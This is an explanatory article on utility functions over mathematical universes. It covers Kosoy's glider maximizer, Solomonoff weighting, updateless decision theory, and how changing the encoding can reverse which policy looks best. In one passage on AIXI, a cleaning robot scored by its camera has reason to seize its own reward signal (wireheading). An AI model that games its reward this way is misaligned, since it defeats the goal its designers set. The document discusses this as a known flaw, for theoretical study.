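# The ontology problem for utility functions over mathematical universes

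## What does it mean to value mathematical universes?

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists use utility functions to describe an agent (a person, a firm, a program) as something whose actions push the world towards higher numbers. This is easy when everybody agrees on what the world contains, but hard when the agent does not know what kind of universe it lives in, because its utility function must then assign values to universes with very different laws, some perhaps without atoms or space. Defining such a function requires an ontology, which is a choice of the kinds of objects and states used to describe all these universes. The ontology problem is how to make that choice and how far the agent's decisions depend on it.

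Much of the discussion goes back to a series of posts that Vanessa Kosoy published under the name Squark on the forum LessWrong between 2013 and 2015. The posts assume some cosmology and a fair amount of computability theory, which the following pages introduce as needed.

### Utility, policies and unknown universes

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, such as taking an umbrella if the sky is grey and leaving it at home otherwise. An agent scores a policy by its expected utility. For each world the agent might be in, it multiplies the utility the policy would bring by the probability of that world, then adds up the results. If a policy brings a utility of 0.9 in a world of probability 0.7 and 0.2 in a world of probability 0.3, its expected utility is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

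The sum needs a value for every world on the list. Suppose the first world consists of particles and the second of continuous fields, and the agent's utility function counts particles of a certain kind. The function is then undefined in the second world, and so is the sum. The agent could strike the second world from the list, but it would then plan as if fields were impossible, however much evidence it gathered for them. Kosoy argues more generally in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) that because an agent has only finite information about its universe, it has to allow for a very large variety of realities and must be able to evaluate its utility function on each reality it can conceive.

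### Level IV and its replacement by strings of bits

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed the widest collection of universes. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), he sorts parallel universes into four levels. Level I consists of regions of our space too distant for us to see, with the same laws but different initial conditions. At Level II, the physical constants and the kinds of particle also differ. Level III adds the branches of the quantum wave function. Level IV contains every other mathematical structure, each with its own fundamental equations.

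*The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) explains that level IV assumes both that the physical world is a mathematical structure and that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. If both assumptions are true, level IV covers every conceivable theory of parallel universes, so there can be no level V.

Level IV can matter to an agent that believes none of this. Kosoy points out that one can read the universes as candidates for the one the agent is in, rather than as places that all exist. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai had already proposed level IV as the default setting for a general decision theory, because nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and because people might care about some structures directly, whether or not they exist physically.

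No one knows how to define a function on the collection of all mathematical structures. Kosoy therefore uses the set of all infinite strings of bits instead, which she claims is conceptually very close. A universe history is a complete record of everything that happens in one universe. An encoding, which is a one-to-one rule for writing histories as 0s and 1s, turns each history into one of these strings.

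The substitution seems to leave out mathematical structures that have more elements than an infinite string has places. Kosoy answers that the agent loses nothing by this, because whatever it perceives in a finite time fits into finitely many bits, and no finite record can force it to accept a larger structure as fundamental. It can still use such structures as models to explain what it sees. One reader replied that observers without this limit are conceivable, and that level IV is supposed to cover whatever is conceivable. That is a fair point about level IV, but it does not help an agent whose own observations are finite.

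### How much each string counts

An average over infinitely many strings needs weights. The standard weights come from the theory of computation, and they favour simple strings.

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, such as a universal Turing machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program can print a zero in a loop. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

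The Solomonoff measure of a string is the probability that the universal machine outputs it when coin flips determine the program. A particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. If one string's shortest program has 10 bits and another's has 13, the first string gets a weight of 1/1,024 and the second 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. (This ignores longer programs that print the same strings, which add a little to both weights.) Kosoy suggests picturing level IV as a universal machine that runs on random bits and outputs universes. The choice of machine is arbitrary, but switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits.

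The measure gives no weight to any single string that no program can print, and a commenter on Kosoy's post challenged her much harder on this than on size. Suppose people find an alien device that seems to be a halting oracle, a box that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. Kosoy proposed testing the device against proofs in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. If every available proof agrees with the device, she argued, the simplest hypothesis is that the device answers in line with ZFC proofs, and that hypothesis needs nothing uncomputable. The commenter then changed the case so that the device always answers within a fixed time, and answers sensibly even where ZFC proves neither answer. With enough testing, people could rule out every simple theory the device might be running, and the oracle hypothesis should become more probable,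 unless its prior weight is zero, in which case no evidence can raise it.

Kosoy fell back on a more general argument, that every testable string is computable, and offered to supply the proof. A string is testable if some program, reading any string bit by bit, can assign a probability to its being the string in question that tends to 1 if it is and to 0 if it isn't. Tegmark, on other grounds, conjectures that only computable structures exist. Kosoy's argument is strong as an argument about evidence but weaker as one about value, since an agent may care about things it could never verify. The commenter was also unwilling to build into an artificial agent a zero that the agent's own reasoning could never change.

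With strings and weights in place, the expected utility is an integral. Write $X$ for the set of infinite bit strings, $\xi$ for the Solomonoff measure and $U$ for the utility function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[U] = \int_X U(x)\, d\xi(x).$$

In words: take the utility of every string, multiply by the string's weight, and add everything up.

Kosoy requires $U$ to be bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed limits, so that the total is finite. If $U$ instead assigned $4^n$ to some history with an $n$-bit program, for every $n$, each of these histories would contribute $2^{-n} \times 4^n = 2^n$, and the sum would grow without limit. Utilities can grow even faster than this, because a short program can describe a huge number. The largest values of an unbounded computable $U$ can outgrow any computable function of program length, while the weights only halve with each bit. The agent's choices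 would then depend on extremely improbable universes with extremely high stakes, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

A reader objected that a person might place unlimited value on living forever. Kosoy replied by giving $T$ years of life a utility of $1 - e^{-T/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant, and endless life a utility of 2. Endless life is then better than any finite life by more than 1, but utility never exceeds 2. The reader liked this approach but remained doubtful, and wondered whether Pascal's mugging might be a reason to abandon numerical utilities altogether.

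### Scoring a policy without updating

The integral alone does not specify what the agent should do. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post, adds that the agent should choose the policy that is best by its prior weighting of all universes, and should not revise that weighting after making observations.

One of Dai's examples shows the difference this makes. An agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If the predictor is accurate, an agent with a policy of paying ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent with a policy of refusing ends with $100 either way. An agent that sees heads and discards the tails world as no longer possible will refuse, whereas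 an updateless agent will pay.

Dai's utility function ranges over the execution histories of programs, and McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the formal version. Kosoy keeps the principle and puts her integral inside it. In her formula the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{val}(\pi; U) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathbb{E}_\xi[U] \;\big|\; \text{the agent implements } \pi \,\big].$$

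The inner expectation is the integral from above, which is a fixed number. The outer expectation is over the agent's logical uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but would take too much computation to derive. The agent is itself a program, and some of the universes in the integral contain it. What this program will do is a mathematical fact, but the agent has not finished computing it. When the agent supposes that its program implements $\pi$, its estimate of the inner expectation changes, because every universe that contains the program then runs differently. The best policy is the one that gives the highest estimate. Dai had no theory of how to form these estimates and used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. Kosoy's formula also assumes a solution to this problem.

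### Utility of what the agent sees, or of what there is

Kosoy came to all this by way of an older formalism. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. A policy here is a function from the history of this exchange to the next action, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect in the environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which does the same work as Kosoy's bound on utility. The universal intelligence of $\pi$ is then its performance over all computable environments, with the simple ones counting most:

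$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu,$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. The ideal agent AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. Nobody can build it, since no program can compute $K$, but it has kept its place as a theoretical ceiling, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as one.

In 2013 Kosoy listed several defects of this measure. One of them she called the ontology problem, a name she credited to a forum user called pengvado. The measure defines utility on actions and observations, and the intrinsic properties of the universe do not enter into it. Take a cleaning robot whose reward depends on its camera image. A clean room and a photograph of a clean room taped over the lens produce the same history, and so the same score. An agent that maximises such a score has every reason to seize control of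 its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. The player's score lives on the screen too. (That the player also stands outside the game, where nothing can damage him, is a separate defect on Kosoy's list.)

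Replacing the reward with a richer utility function does not by itself help. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utility functions, but these still take histories of actions and percepts as input. Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so some histories break off. A utility function on strings therefore has to assign a value to strings that stop, a difficulty that also bears on whole universes. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action earns 1 at each step, while a risky action either earns 2 or ends the history, with equal probability. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and the weights sum to 1. If a broken history earns nothing further, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If one ignores the broken histories and renormalises the rest, always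 taking the risk is worth 2.

The direct remedy for the ontology problem is to let the utility function take the universe itself as input, as Kosoy's $U(x)$ does. But $x$ is a string of bits, and a bit means nothing until someone fixes an encoding. Consider a universe that consists of a single lamp over an endless series of days. In one encoding, 1 stands for a day when the lamp is lit, and in another it stands for a day when the lamp is dark. A utility function that rewards 1s therefore rewards light under the first encoding and darkness under the second. Tegmark avoids this problem by identifying a structure with the whole class of its equivalent descriptions, which removes everything that depends on the notation. A function on bit strings takes only one description of each universe as input, so someone has to choose which description to use.

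In the lamp universe, the goal can easily be repaired by stating it in terms of the lamp and letting the encoding translate it into bits. The weights are harder to repair because the Solomonoff measure assigns them to strings, not to the histories they encode. If a given history of the lamp has a 10-bit program under one encoding and a 13-bit program under another, switching from the first to the second cuts its weight to an eighth, even though the history and the goal are unchanged.

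## How is a goal carried from one universe to all the others?

In the lamp universe, anyone could restate the goal by hand. For harder cases, Kosoy has a general recipe that starts from a home universe, the kind in which somebody first defined the goal, and extends the utility function from there to every string of bits. Her example in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* is the glider maximizer, an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants as many gliders as possible.

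### The glider maximizer at home

The Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970, is a toy universe with a single law. Its space is an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and its time runs in steps called generations. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead in the next generation.

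A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels across the grid. Carvalho (2011), in *Hacker's Symbol*, draws it as three live cells in a row, a fourth above the right end, and a fifth diagonally above and to the left of the fourth. After four generations the same shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

The agent is a pattern of cells too, and as *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* points out, Life has no built-in border between an agent and its environment. The effects of what the agent does spread by at most one cell per generation, because each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours. If the agent were a single cell (a real one would be vastly bigger), it could influence a square of $(2t+1)^2$ cells in generation $t$. The stack of all these squares is the agent's forward light cone, $V$, and the agent counts only the gliders inside it:

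$$U_{\text{home}}(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, n_t(h).$$

Here $h$ is a history of the Game of Life, $n_t(h)$ is the number of gliders in $V$ at generation $t$, and $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Some stored copies of Kosoy's post are missing the formula images, so this formula and the next are reconstructed from her definitions in words and her replies to readers.

The factor $\beta^t$ is a time discount. With $\beta = 0.9$, a glider in generation 10 counts for 0.35 and a glider in generation 100 for about 0.00003. One reader took $\beta$ for a list of the moments that matter to the agent, and worried that an artificial agent would stop caring once the list ran out. Kosoy replied that every moment matters, but later ones matter less, and that the sum would diverge without the discount. With the discount, utility is bounded even though $V$ keeps growing, because there can never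 be more gliders than cells and the discounted number of cells in $V$ is finite. For $\beta = 1/2$, that number is $\sum_t (2t+1)^2/2^t = 34$.

### Extending the count to every string

An agent with only this utility function has to assume that it lives in the Game of Life. Kosoy wants to remove this assumption, so that the agent looks for appearances of Life in whatever universe it inhabits and maximises gliders there.

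For this she needs an encoding $f$ that turns histories of $V$ into infinite strings of bits. A simple one lists the cells generation by generation, with 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. Generation 0 takes up the first bit, generation 1 the next nine and generation 2 the next 25. The inverse $f^{-1}$ turns any infinite string, whatever produced it, into a history of live and dead cells. Most strings decode to something like television static. This is intentional, because if $f$ encoded only the histories that obey Conway's law, every string would decode to a lawful Life universe, and the agent would be as dogmatic as before.

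The multiversal utility function therefore has to score histories in which the law fails in some places, or everywhere. Kosoy checks it cell by cell. Take a cell at generation 8 and look at the same cell and its eight neighbours at generation 7. Conway's law says whether the cell should now be alive. If the history agrees, the cell is lawful, and if not, it is faulty. (Generation 0 has no predecessor, and at the edge of the light cone some neighbours lie outside it, so these cells need a convention of their own.) Write $W(h)$ for the set of lawful cells. Then

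$$U(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \Big( n_t\big(W(h)\big) - \alpha\, v_t(h) \Big), \qquad h = f^{-1}(x),$$

where $n_t(W(h))$ is the number of gliders among the lawful cells of generation $t$, $v_t(h)$ is the number of faulty cells, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose that generation 3 contains two gliders and five faulty cells, with $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. It then contributes $0.729 \times (2 - 0.5)$, or about 1.09. An empty grid obeys the law everywhere, since dead cells without live neighbours stay dead, and scores 0. Random static breaks the law in about half its cells and scores below 0 unless $\alpha$ is tiny.

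The penalty per faulty cell is only one way to score the faulty region. Kosoy listed three in 2014. The region can count for nothing. Each faulty cell can count for a constant amount, discounted over time, which becomes the 2015 formula if the constant is negative. Or the score can depend on the area of the boundary between the lawful and faulty regions. The boundary rule makes scattered faults much worse than concentrated ones. Within one generation, a solid block of 10 by 10 faulty cells has a boundary of 40 cell edges, while 100 isolated faulty cells have a boundary of 400. Kosoy didn't argue for any of the three over the others. The home goal doesn't settle the choice either, because it doesn't cover universes in which Conway's law fails, so whoever extends the goal has to add this preference.

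She did argue for adding the two parts instead of multiplying them. Expected utility multiplies each history's utility by its weight, so a utility of zero has the same effect as a weight of zero. If one faulty cell reduced a history's utility to zero, the agent would behave as though it were certain that Conway's law never fails. With a sum, histories with faulty cells still affect its decisions. The agent then has no prior belief that its universe obeys the law, though it may strongly prefer one that does.

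The recipe also requires the goal to be local, so that it still makes sense on the lawful region alone. Gliders are small, so one can count them without looking at the rest of the grid. A goal such as "the live cells never outnumber the dead ones" depends on the whole grid at once, and it isn't obvious how to score it when half the cells are faulty.

All of this depends on the choice of $f$. Kosoy holds that another encoding would change expected utilities only by a bounded factor, but that claim needs closer examination.

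### The button that nobody presses

Boundedness keeps the expected utility finite, but Kosoy thinks a reasonable utility function must meet one more condition. Her example is the procrastination paradox, set in a universe that contains only an agent and a button. The agent may press the button at any time, and its utility is 1 if it ever does and 0 if it never does. At each moment, waiting seems harmless because the agent can press the button later and still get a utility of 1. An agent that always reasons this way never presses the button, so it gets 0.

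Kosoy blames the utility function. A history can be written as a string whose $t$-th bit is 1 if the agent presses the button at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. Let $x_n$ be the history in which the agent presses only at time $n$, and let $x_\infty$ be the all-zero history, in which it never presses. Two strings are close if they agree on a long initial stretch, so $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ converge to $x_\infty$. The utility is 1 for every $x_n$ but 0 for $x_\infty$.

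Kosoy rules out such drops. A utility function $U$ is upper semicontinuous if, whenever strings $x_n$ converge to a string $x$,

$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} U(x_n) \le U(x).$$

Upper semicontinuity means that utility may jump up in the limit but never down. If every $x_n$ has a utility of at least $c$, so does the limit, so an agent that loses nothing by postponing at each step loses nothing by postponing forever. Giving a press at time $n$ the utility $\beta^n$ repairs the button universe. The utilities of the $x_n$ then fall to 0, which is also the utility of never pressing, and the agent has a reason to press at once. Kosoy claims that upper semicontinuity resolves the paradox in the form that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave it in 2013. She left out the proof of this general claim, but the argument about the limit follows directly from the definition.

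Upward jumps, such as Kosoy's bonus for endless life, do no harm.

Kosoy also used the condition to answer a question from Wei Dai. An agent may have to decide whether to search for a fast method of solving NP-complete problems, a large class of problems with no known fast solution. It cannot tell whether the search would ever end, so Dai asked how it could decide without something like a probability that a program halts. Kosoy answered that the agent only needs to know whether the search would succeed within some finite time $T$, because a later success would not justify the search. Such a $T$ exists because the utility function is upper semicontinuous. As the date of success moves towards infinity, the history converges to one in which the search never succeeds, so the utility of a very late success can be at most slightly higher than the utility of no success.

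Every computable utility function satisfies the condition, because a program that calculates a utility to a given precision can read only finitely many bits before it produces its output. For example, when the glider count uses the simple encoding and $\beta = 1/2$, the first 12,341 bits cover generations 0 to 20, and all later gliders together add less than 0.002.

But "close" here means close as strings, so whether a utility function meets the condition depends on the encoding. For example, we can add a lamp to the button universe that is lit or dark each day, and choose an encoding whose first bit records whether the agent ever presses the button. Histories with a press then start with 1 and histories without one start with 0, so histories with a press can no longer converge to one without. The troublesome utility function now meets the condition, even though the agent faces the same problem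 as before.

No program could translate the ordinary day-by-day record into this encoding, because it would have to keep checking the button forever before it could write 0 as the first bit. If programs can translate between two encodings in both directions, a utility function that is upper semicontinuous under one is also upper semicontinuous under the other, because each output bit of such a program depends on finitely many input bits. Kosoy's condition therefore means the same thing under any encodings that programs can convert into one another.

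### A Game of Life on a laptop

The function $U$ interprets one string as one history of cells. A reader of Kosoy's post could not see how this would find the Game of Life in an arbitrary universe, and asked whether $U$ could recognise the cells of a game running on his computer.

The function $f$ does not have to locate the laptop running Life, because the Solomonoff measure includes programs that do. Suppose that a program $P$ prints a complete description of our physical universe. Read through $f$, this description is almost certainly static. A longer program can run $P$, find the laptop in the description, read the cell values out of its memory and print them in the format that $f$ takes as input. Its output is a Life history with gliders in it, which is part of the same sum over all strings. Kosoy argues that the extraction step is short, because the laptop's memory encodes the cells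 in a natural way, so the history receives a significant weight. The laptop runs a finite grid for a finite time, so the program also has to fill in the rest of the infinite history, for instance with dead cells.

A string's weight is "significant" here relative to the other strings in which the number of gliders varies with what the agent does. If the extraction step takes 200 bits, the Life history has $2^{-200}$ of the weight of the raw description of the universe. But the raw description looks like static whichever policy the agent follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between policies. Among the strings that do affect the choice, relative weight depends on the difference in description length. A second laptop that takes 210 bits to find and read counts for about a thousandth as much as the first.

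Oddly, the same reasoning suggests that if the agent only writes a starting grid on a sheet of paper, the formula gives the paper nearly as much credit as a computer running the grid. A program can read the grid out of the description of the universe and apply Conway's law itself, and it need not be much longer than a program that reads the whole run from a laptop.

Kosoy expects utility functions for human preferences to have a similar form, with an innate model of the world in place of the Game of Life. This would be a model that people inherit or acquire in early childhood, and it would consist mostly of humans, their emotions and their dealings with each other. An agent with such a utility function would care about anything that a short program can decode into the model's concepts, including biological humans and whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of individual brains.

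### Dust and rocks

Counting every decoding raises the question of whether gliders are everywhere. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) explores a similar idea, which it calls the dust theory. In this theory, events scattered through space and time make up a conscious mind if some way of putting them together yields the right pattern. Since some arrangement yields any given pattern, every possible mind and world exists in the dust. Kosoy noted the similarity to her own construction, which differs in weighting each decoding by its complexity.

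The same difficulty arises in philosophical arguments about computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states. For example, a rock can be said to implement a machine that runs through the states A, B, A. The rock's exact physical state is never the same twice, so one can define "A" as its state at noon or at two o'clock, and "B" as its state at one o'clock. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must meet stricter conditions. The object must also behave correctly in cases that did not happen, such as a different starting state, and if the machine's state has many parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the object. A laptop that runs Life meets both conditions, since every cell has its own place in memory and a change to one cell would have changed the later ones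 correctly.

Complexity weighting instead allows Putnam's dictionary but gives longer dictionaries less weight. A grid of 100 by 100 cells over 1,000 generations contains ten million cell values. A dictionary that reads this history off a rock has to list them all, because the rock does nothing to produce them, and a list of ten million bits has a weight of about $2^{-10{,}000{,}000}$. A shorter program could include only Conway's law and the starting grid, but it would compute the gliders itself without using the rock. Its output would stay the same whatever anyone did to the rock, so the agent would have no reason to treat one rock differently from another.

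For an agent that has to act, this answer is better than a strict definition of implementation, because it also covers borderline cases such as a slightly defective simulation. But the answer depends on how simplicity is measured. One could design a universal machine with a built-in instruction for reading gliders off rocks, and Putnam's dictionary would be short on that machine.

### Is finding the gliders the real work?

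Another reader of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* agreed with its aim but thought the formula left out the difficult part. Explanations of the world have levels, with physics at the bottom and the things people care about usually much higher up. The Game of Life in our universe might be software on a computer made of atoms, so something has to connect the atoms to the gliders. If $f$ makes the connection, the reader argued, nearly all the work lies in defining $f$. If Solomonoff induction is supposed to make it, the reader expected it to fail, because it would probably find models of physics alone. Even if it found explanations with several levels, they might not be the levels humans use. And if the agent cared only about models in which the Life cells appear directly and without error, everything it cared about would depend on a very peculiar event, because a cosmic ray that flips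 one bit in the computer's memory would break the match.

The reader preferred to give the inductive process a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life. Hypotheses that made good use of the simulator would be shorter, and one could find Life in the universe by inspecting how the winning hypothesis used it. But a hypothesis could easily include its own simulator, especially if the Life in the universe deviated slightly from the rules. The reader suggested making the supplied simulator require less computation, or providing some information only through it, but admitted that both tricks had serious flaws.

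Kosoy answered that the reader was thinking of the string as a sequence of observations, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction, which looks for the program that best predicts what comes next. In her construction, the string has no fixed relation to any description of the physical universe. All programs contribute, and those whose contributions depend on the agent's policy print the universe in a form that suits $f$. Neither $f$ nor the agent needs the single correct explanation with all its levels. She referred the reader to the next post in the series, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015), for the relation between the levels. That post lets a physical theory and a utility function use different encodings.

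Her answer works well for gliders. It also handles the cosmic ray, because the penalty is additive. If a ray flips one cell in generation $t$, that cell is faulty and adds a penalty of $\alpha\beta^t$. In the next generation the computer applies Conway's law to the flipped grid, so all the cells are lawful again. The flip may destroy a glider, but the rest of the history keeps its value.

The objection still applies to human values. A glider and a faulty cell can each be defined exactly in a few lines. Nobody has written down the innate human model in comparable detail, with an encoding of its histories and a test for where it breaks down. The sum over programs will find whatever matches a given description, but people still have to supply the description, and the reader's worry about levels that humans do not use also applies to this step.

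### Shifted copies and the far future

A program can skip the early part of a history and start printing at a later moment, just as it can extract a laptop's memory from a universe. Skipping ahead affects the time discount.

Take a history and drop its first $n$ steps. To print what remains, a program needs the original program and the number $n$, so it is longer by about $K(n)$ bits, where $K(n)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $n$. The shifted copy therefore has about $2^{-K(n)}$ times the weight of the original. An event at time $t$ in the original happens at time $t-n$ in the copy, where the agent discounts it less. If $\gamma(t)$ is the discount that somebody wrote into the utility function, such as $\beta^t$, the total importance of an event at time $t$ is roughly

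$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}(t) \approx \sum_{n=0}^{t} 2^{-K(n)}\, \gamma(t-n).$$

The term with $n = t$, in which the copy begins at the event itself, is already about $2^{-K(t)}$. For most values of $t$, this is roughly $1/(t \log t \log\log t \cdots)$, with logarithms to base 2. For a typical $t$ near one million, it is about one in 200 million, up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine. The written discount with $\beta = 0.9$ would have reduced the same event's weight to a fraction with more than 45,000 zeros after the decimal point.

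Kosoy conjectured that the effective discount falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. This is supported by a standard theorem that $2^{-K(t)}$ is, up to a constant factor, at least as large as every computable weighting of the whole numbers with a finite sum. So an agent whose utility function gives little or no weight to the distant future will still care about it a good deal, because the distant future of one universe is the beginning of another. The choice of $\beta$ has only a limited effect. The usual reason for an exponential discount is that it treats every starting moment alike, but this reason is also weaker here because a string of bits has a definite beginning.

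Wei Dai had earlier made a similar proposal himself, in which the value of a slice of time could not exceed its measure, and slices that take more bits to locate have a smaller measure. Yudkowsky found it suspicious that later events should be less real because they are harder to locate. Kosoy disagreed, and argued that the weighting needs no separate assumption because a part of a universe can count as a universe in its own right. She added that without some penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains would dominate the agent's utility. These are hypothetical observers that form from random fluctuations, and they might vastly outnumber ordinary observers in a universe that lasts long enough.

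Dai accepted that some penalty was necessary but doubted that it should be this one. Some very late times have short descriptions. The number $2^{1000}$ can be described in perhaps 20 bits on a convenient machine, while most numbers of that size take about 1,000 bits. Under this penalty, a day that begins $2^{1000}$ seconds after the start of the universe would matter about $2^{980}$ times as much as an ordinary day from the same era, even if the same things happened on both. Dai, who used the far larger number 3^^^3 as his example, saw no reason to care more about simply described times. He thought the Solomonoff measure might only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of the multiverse, not determine how much it should care.

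Kosoy replied with her picture of level IV as a universal machine that runs on random bits. Stretches of history that are easy to locate appear more often at the start of its outputs, so there is more of them. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality is like this, and why only the machine's output should matter and not its hidden computations. His doubt seems justified, because the picture restates the weighting and is not a reason to adopt it. Kosoy conceded in part, agreeing that if any bounded utility function is allowed, the measure fixes only how utility times weight behaves in the long run. But a computable utility function cannot remove the advantage of simply described times, because it would have to discount each moment in proportion to its simplicity, and no program can compute $K$.

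## How does the encoding change which policy looks best?

Changing the encoding can reverse the order of two policies, even with only two worlds. Kosoy claims in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that the encoding hardly affects which policy looks best. She grants that her construction seems to depend strongly on the encoding $f$, but argues that replacing $f$ with another encoding $g$ only changes the weights by a bounded factor, roughly $2^K$, where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the translation between the two. She is right about the weights, but a bounded change in them can still change which policy ranks higher.

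### A change of encoding is a change of weights

Let $h$ be a universe history and $U(h)$ its utility. The encoding $f$ writes $h$ as the string $f(h)$, and the Solomonoff measure gives this string the weight $w_f(h) = \xi(f(h))$. The encoding $g$ writes the same history as $g(h)$, with the weight $w_g(h) = \xi(g(h))$. The two expected utilities are

$$\mathbb{E}_f[U] = \sum_h w_f(h)\, U(h), \qquad \mathbb{E}_g[U] = \sum_h w_g(h)\, U(h).$$

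The sums stand in for the integral, which behaves the same way. As in the lamp universe, the goal is unchanged and only the weights differ. An agent that switches from $f$ to $g$ therefore chooses exactly as it would if it kept $f$ and changed how much each history counts.

To see how far a weight can move, suppose that a program $T$ turns any history written in $f$ into the same history written in $g$. Such a program is a transcoder. Take any program that prints $f(h)$ and pass its output through $T$. The combination prints $g(h)$, and it is longer than the original by about $K(T)$ bits. In terms of coin flips, the first flips spell out $T$ with probability $2^{-K(T)}$, and from then on the machine does what it would have done anyway, with its output translated. So the weight of $h$ can fall by a factor of at most $2^{K(T)}$. The inverse transcoder $T^{-1}$, which turns $g$ back into $f$,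 limits how far the weight can rise:

$$2^{-K(T)} \;\le\; \frac{w_g(h)}{w_f(h)} \;\le\; 2^{K(T^{-1})}.$$

Both limits hold up to a constant factor, which accounts for the extra code needed to join two programs. They also require that $T$ exists. No program could translate the daily record of the button universe into the encoding whose first bit reveals whether the agent ever presses the button, so there is no bound for that pair.

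*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves a closely related result, that a simple one-to-one change of notation alters each weight of the form $2^{-K}$ by no more than a constant factor. This is useful because treating all values as equally likely can give different answers in different notations. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and treats every probability of heads, $\theta$, as equally likely. The chance that $\theta$ is below 1/4 is then 1/4. If they instead describe the coin by $\theta' = \sqrt{\theta}$ and treat every value of $\theta'$ as equally likely, the same event is that $\theta'$ is below 1/2, and its chance is 1/2.

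Hutter adds that the shortest program for translating backwards is at most a constant longer than the shortest one for translating forwards. A program can invert $T$ by trying one input after another until $T$ produces a given string (for infinite strings, it can do this bit by bit). The search may take an extremely long time, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only program length. $K(T)$ and $K(T^{-1})$ are therefore nearly equal, which is why Kosoy can use a single $K$.

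### Two worlds and two policies

This invented example uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. World 1 has a 20-bit program that prints its history in the format of $f$, and world 2 has an 18-bit program that prints its history in the format of $g$. Transcoding adds 5 bits in either direction. Policy A scores 0.6 in world 1 and zero in world 2, while policy B scores zero in world 1 and 0.9 in world 2. A history in the wrong format decodes to noise and scores zero whatever the agent does.

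| | Under $f$ | Under $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Program for world 1 | 20 bits | 25 bits |
| Program for world 2 | 23 bits | 18 bits |
| Score of policy A | $0.6 \times 2^{-20}$ | $0.6 \times 2^{-25}$ |
| Score of policy B | $0.9 \times 2^{-23}$ | $0.9 \times 2^{-18}$ |
| Better policy | A, by 5.33 to 1 | B, by 192 to 1 |

Under $f$, world 2 needs a transcoder, which divides its weight by 32, so the agent should choose A. Under $g$, world 1 needs the transcoder, so the agent should choose B. Switching from $f$ to $g$ changes the ratio between the two policies' scores by a factor of $5.33 \times 192 = 1{,}024$, or $2^{10}$. This is the most the bound allows, because one weight fell by a factor of $2^5$ and the other rose by the same factor. Kosoy's $2^K$ is the right limit for a single weight, but the ratio between two policies' scores can change by up to $2^{2K}$.

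Making the programs longer does not remove the disagreement between the encodings. If we add a million bits to both worlds' programs, making them 1,000,020 and 1,000,018 bits long, every score shrinks by the same factor. A still leads by 5.33 to 1 under $f$, and B still leads by 192 to 1 under $g$. Much of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity would treat a 5-bit transcoder as negligible here, because it mostly studies how complexity grows as strings get longer. But which policy looks best depends on the length of the transcoders compared with the difference in length between the two programs, not with the lengths of the programs themselves.

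The reversal requires two worlds that favor different policies. If both policies matter only in world 1, where A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.5, switching from $f$ to $g$ divides both scores by 32, and A's score is still 1.2 times B's. A also stays ahead if B earns something in other worlds but never more than A does there, since no choice of positive weights can then raise B's score above A's. The order also stays the same if several worlds matter but all of them are natural in the same encoding, because their weights then rise and fall together.

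### How large a lead is safe?

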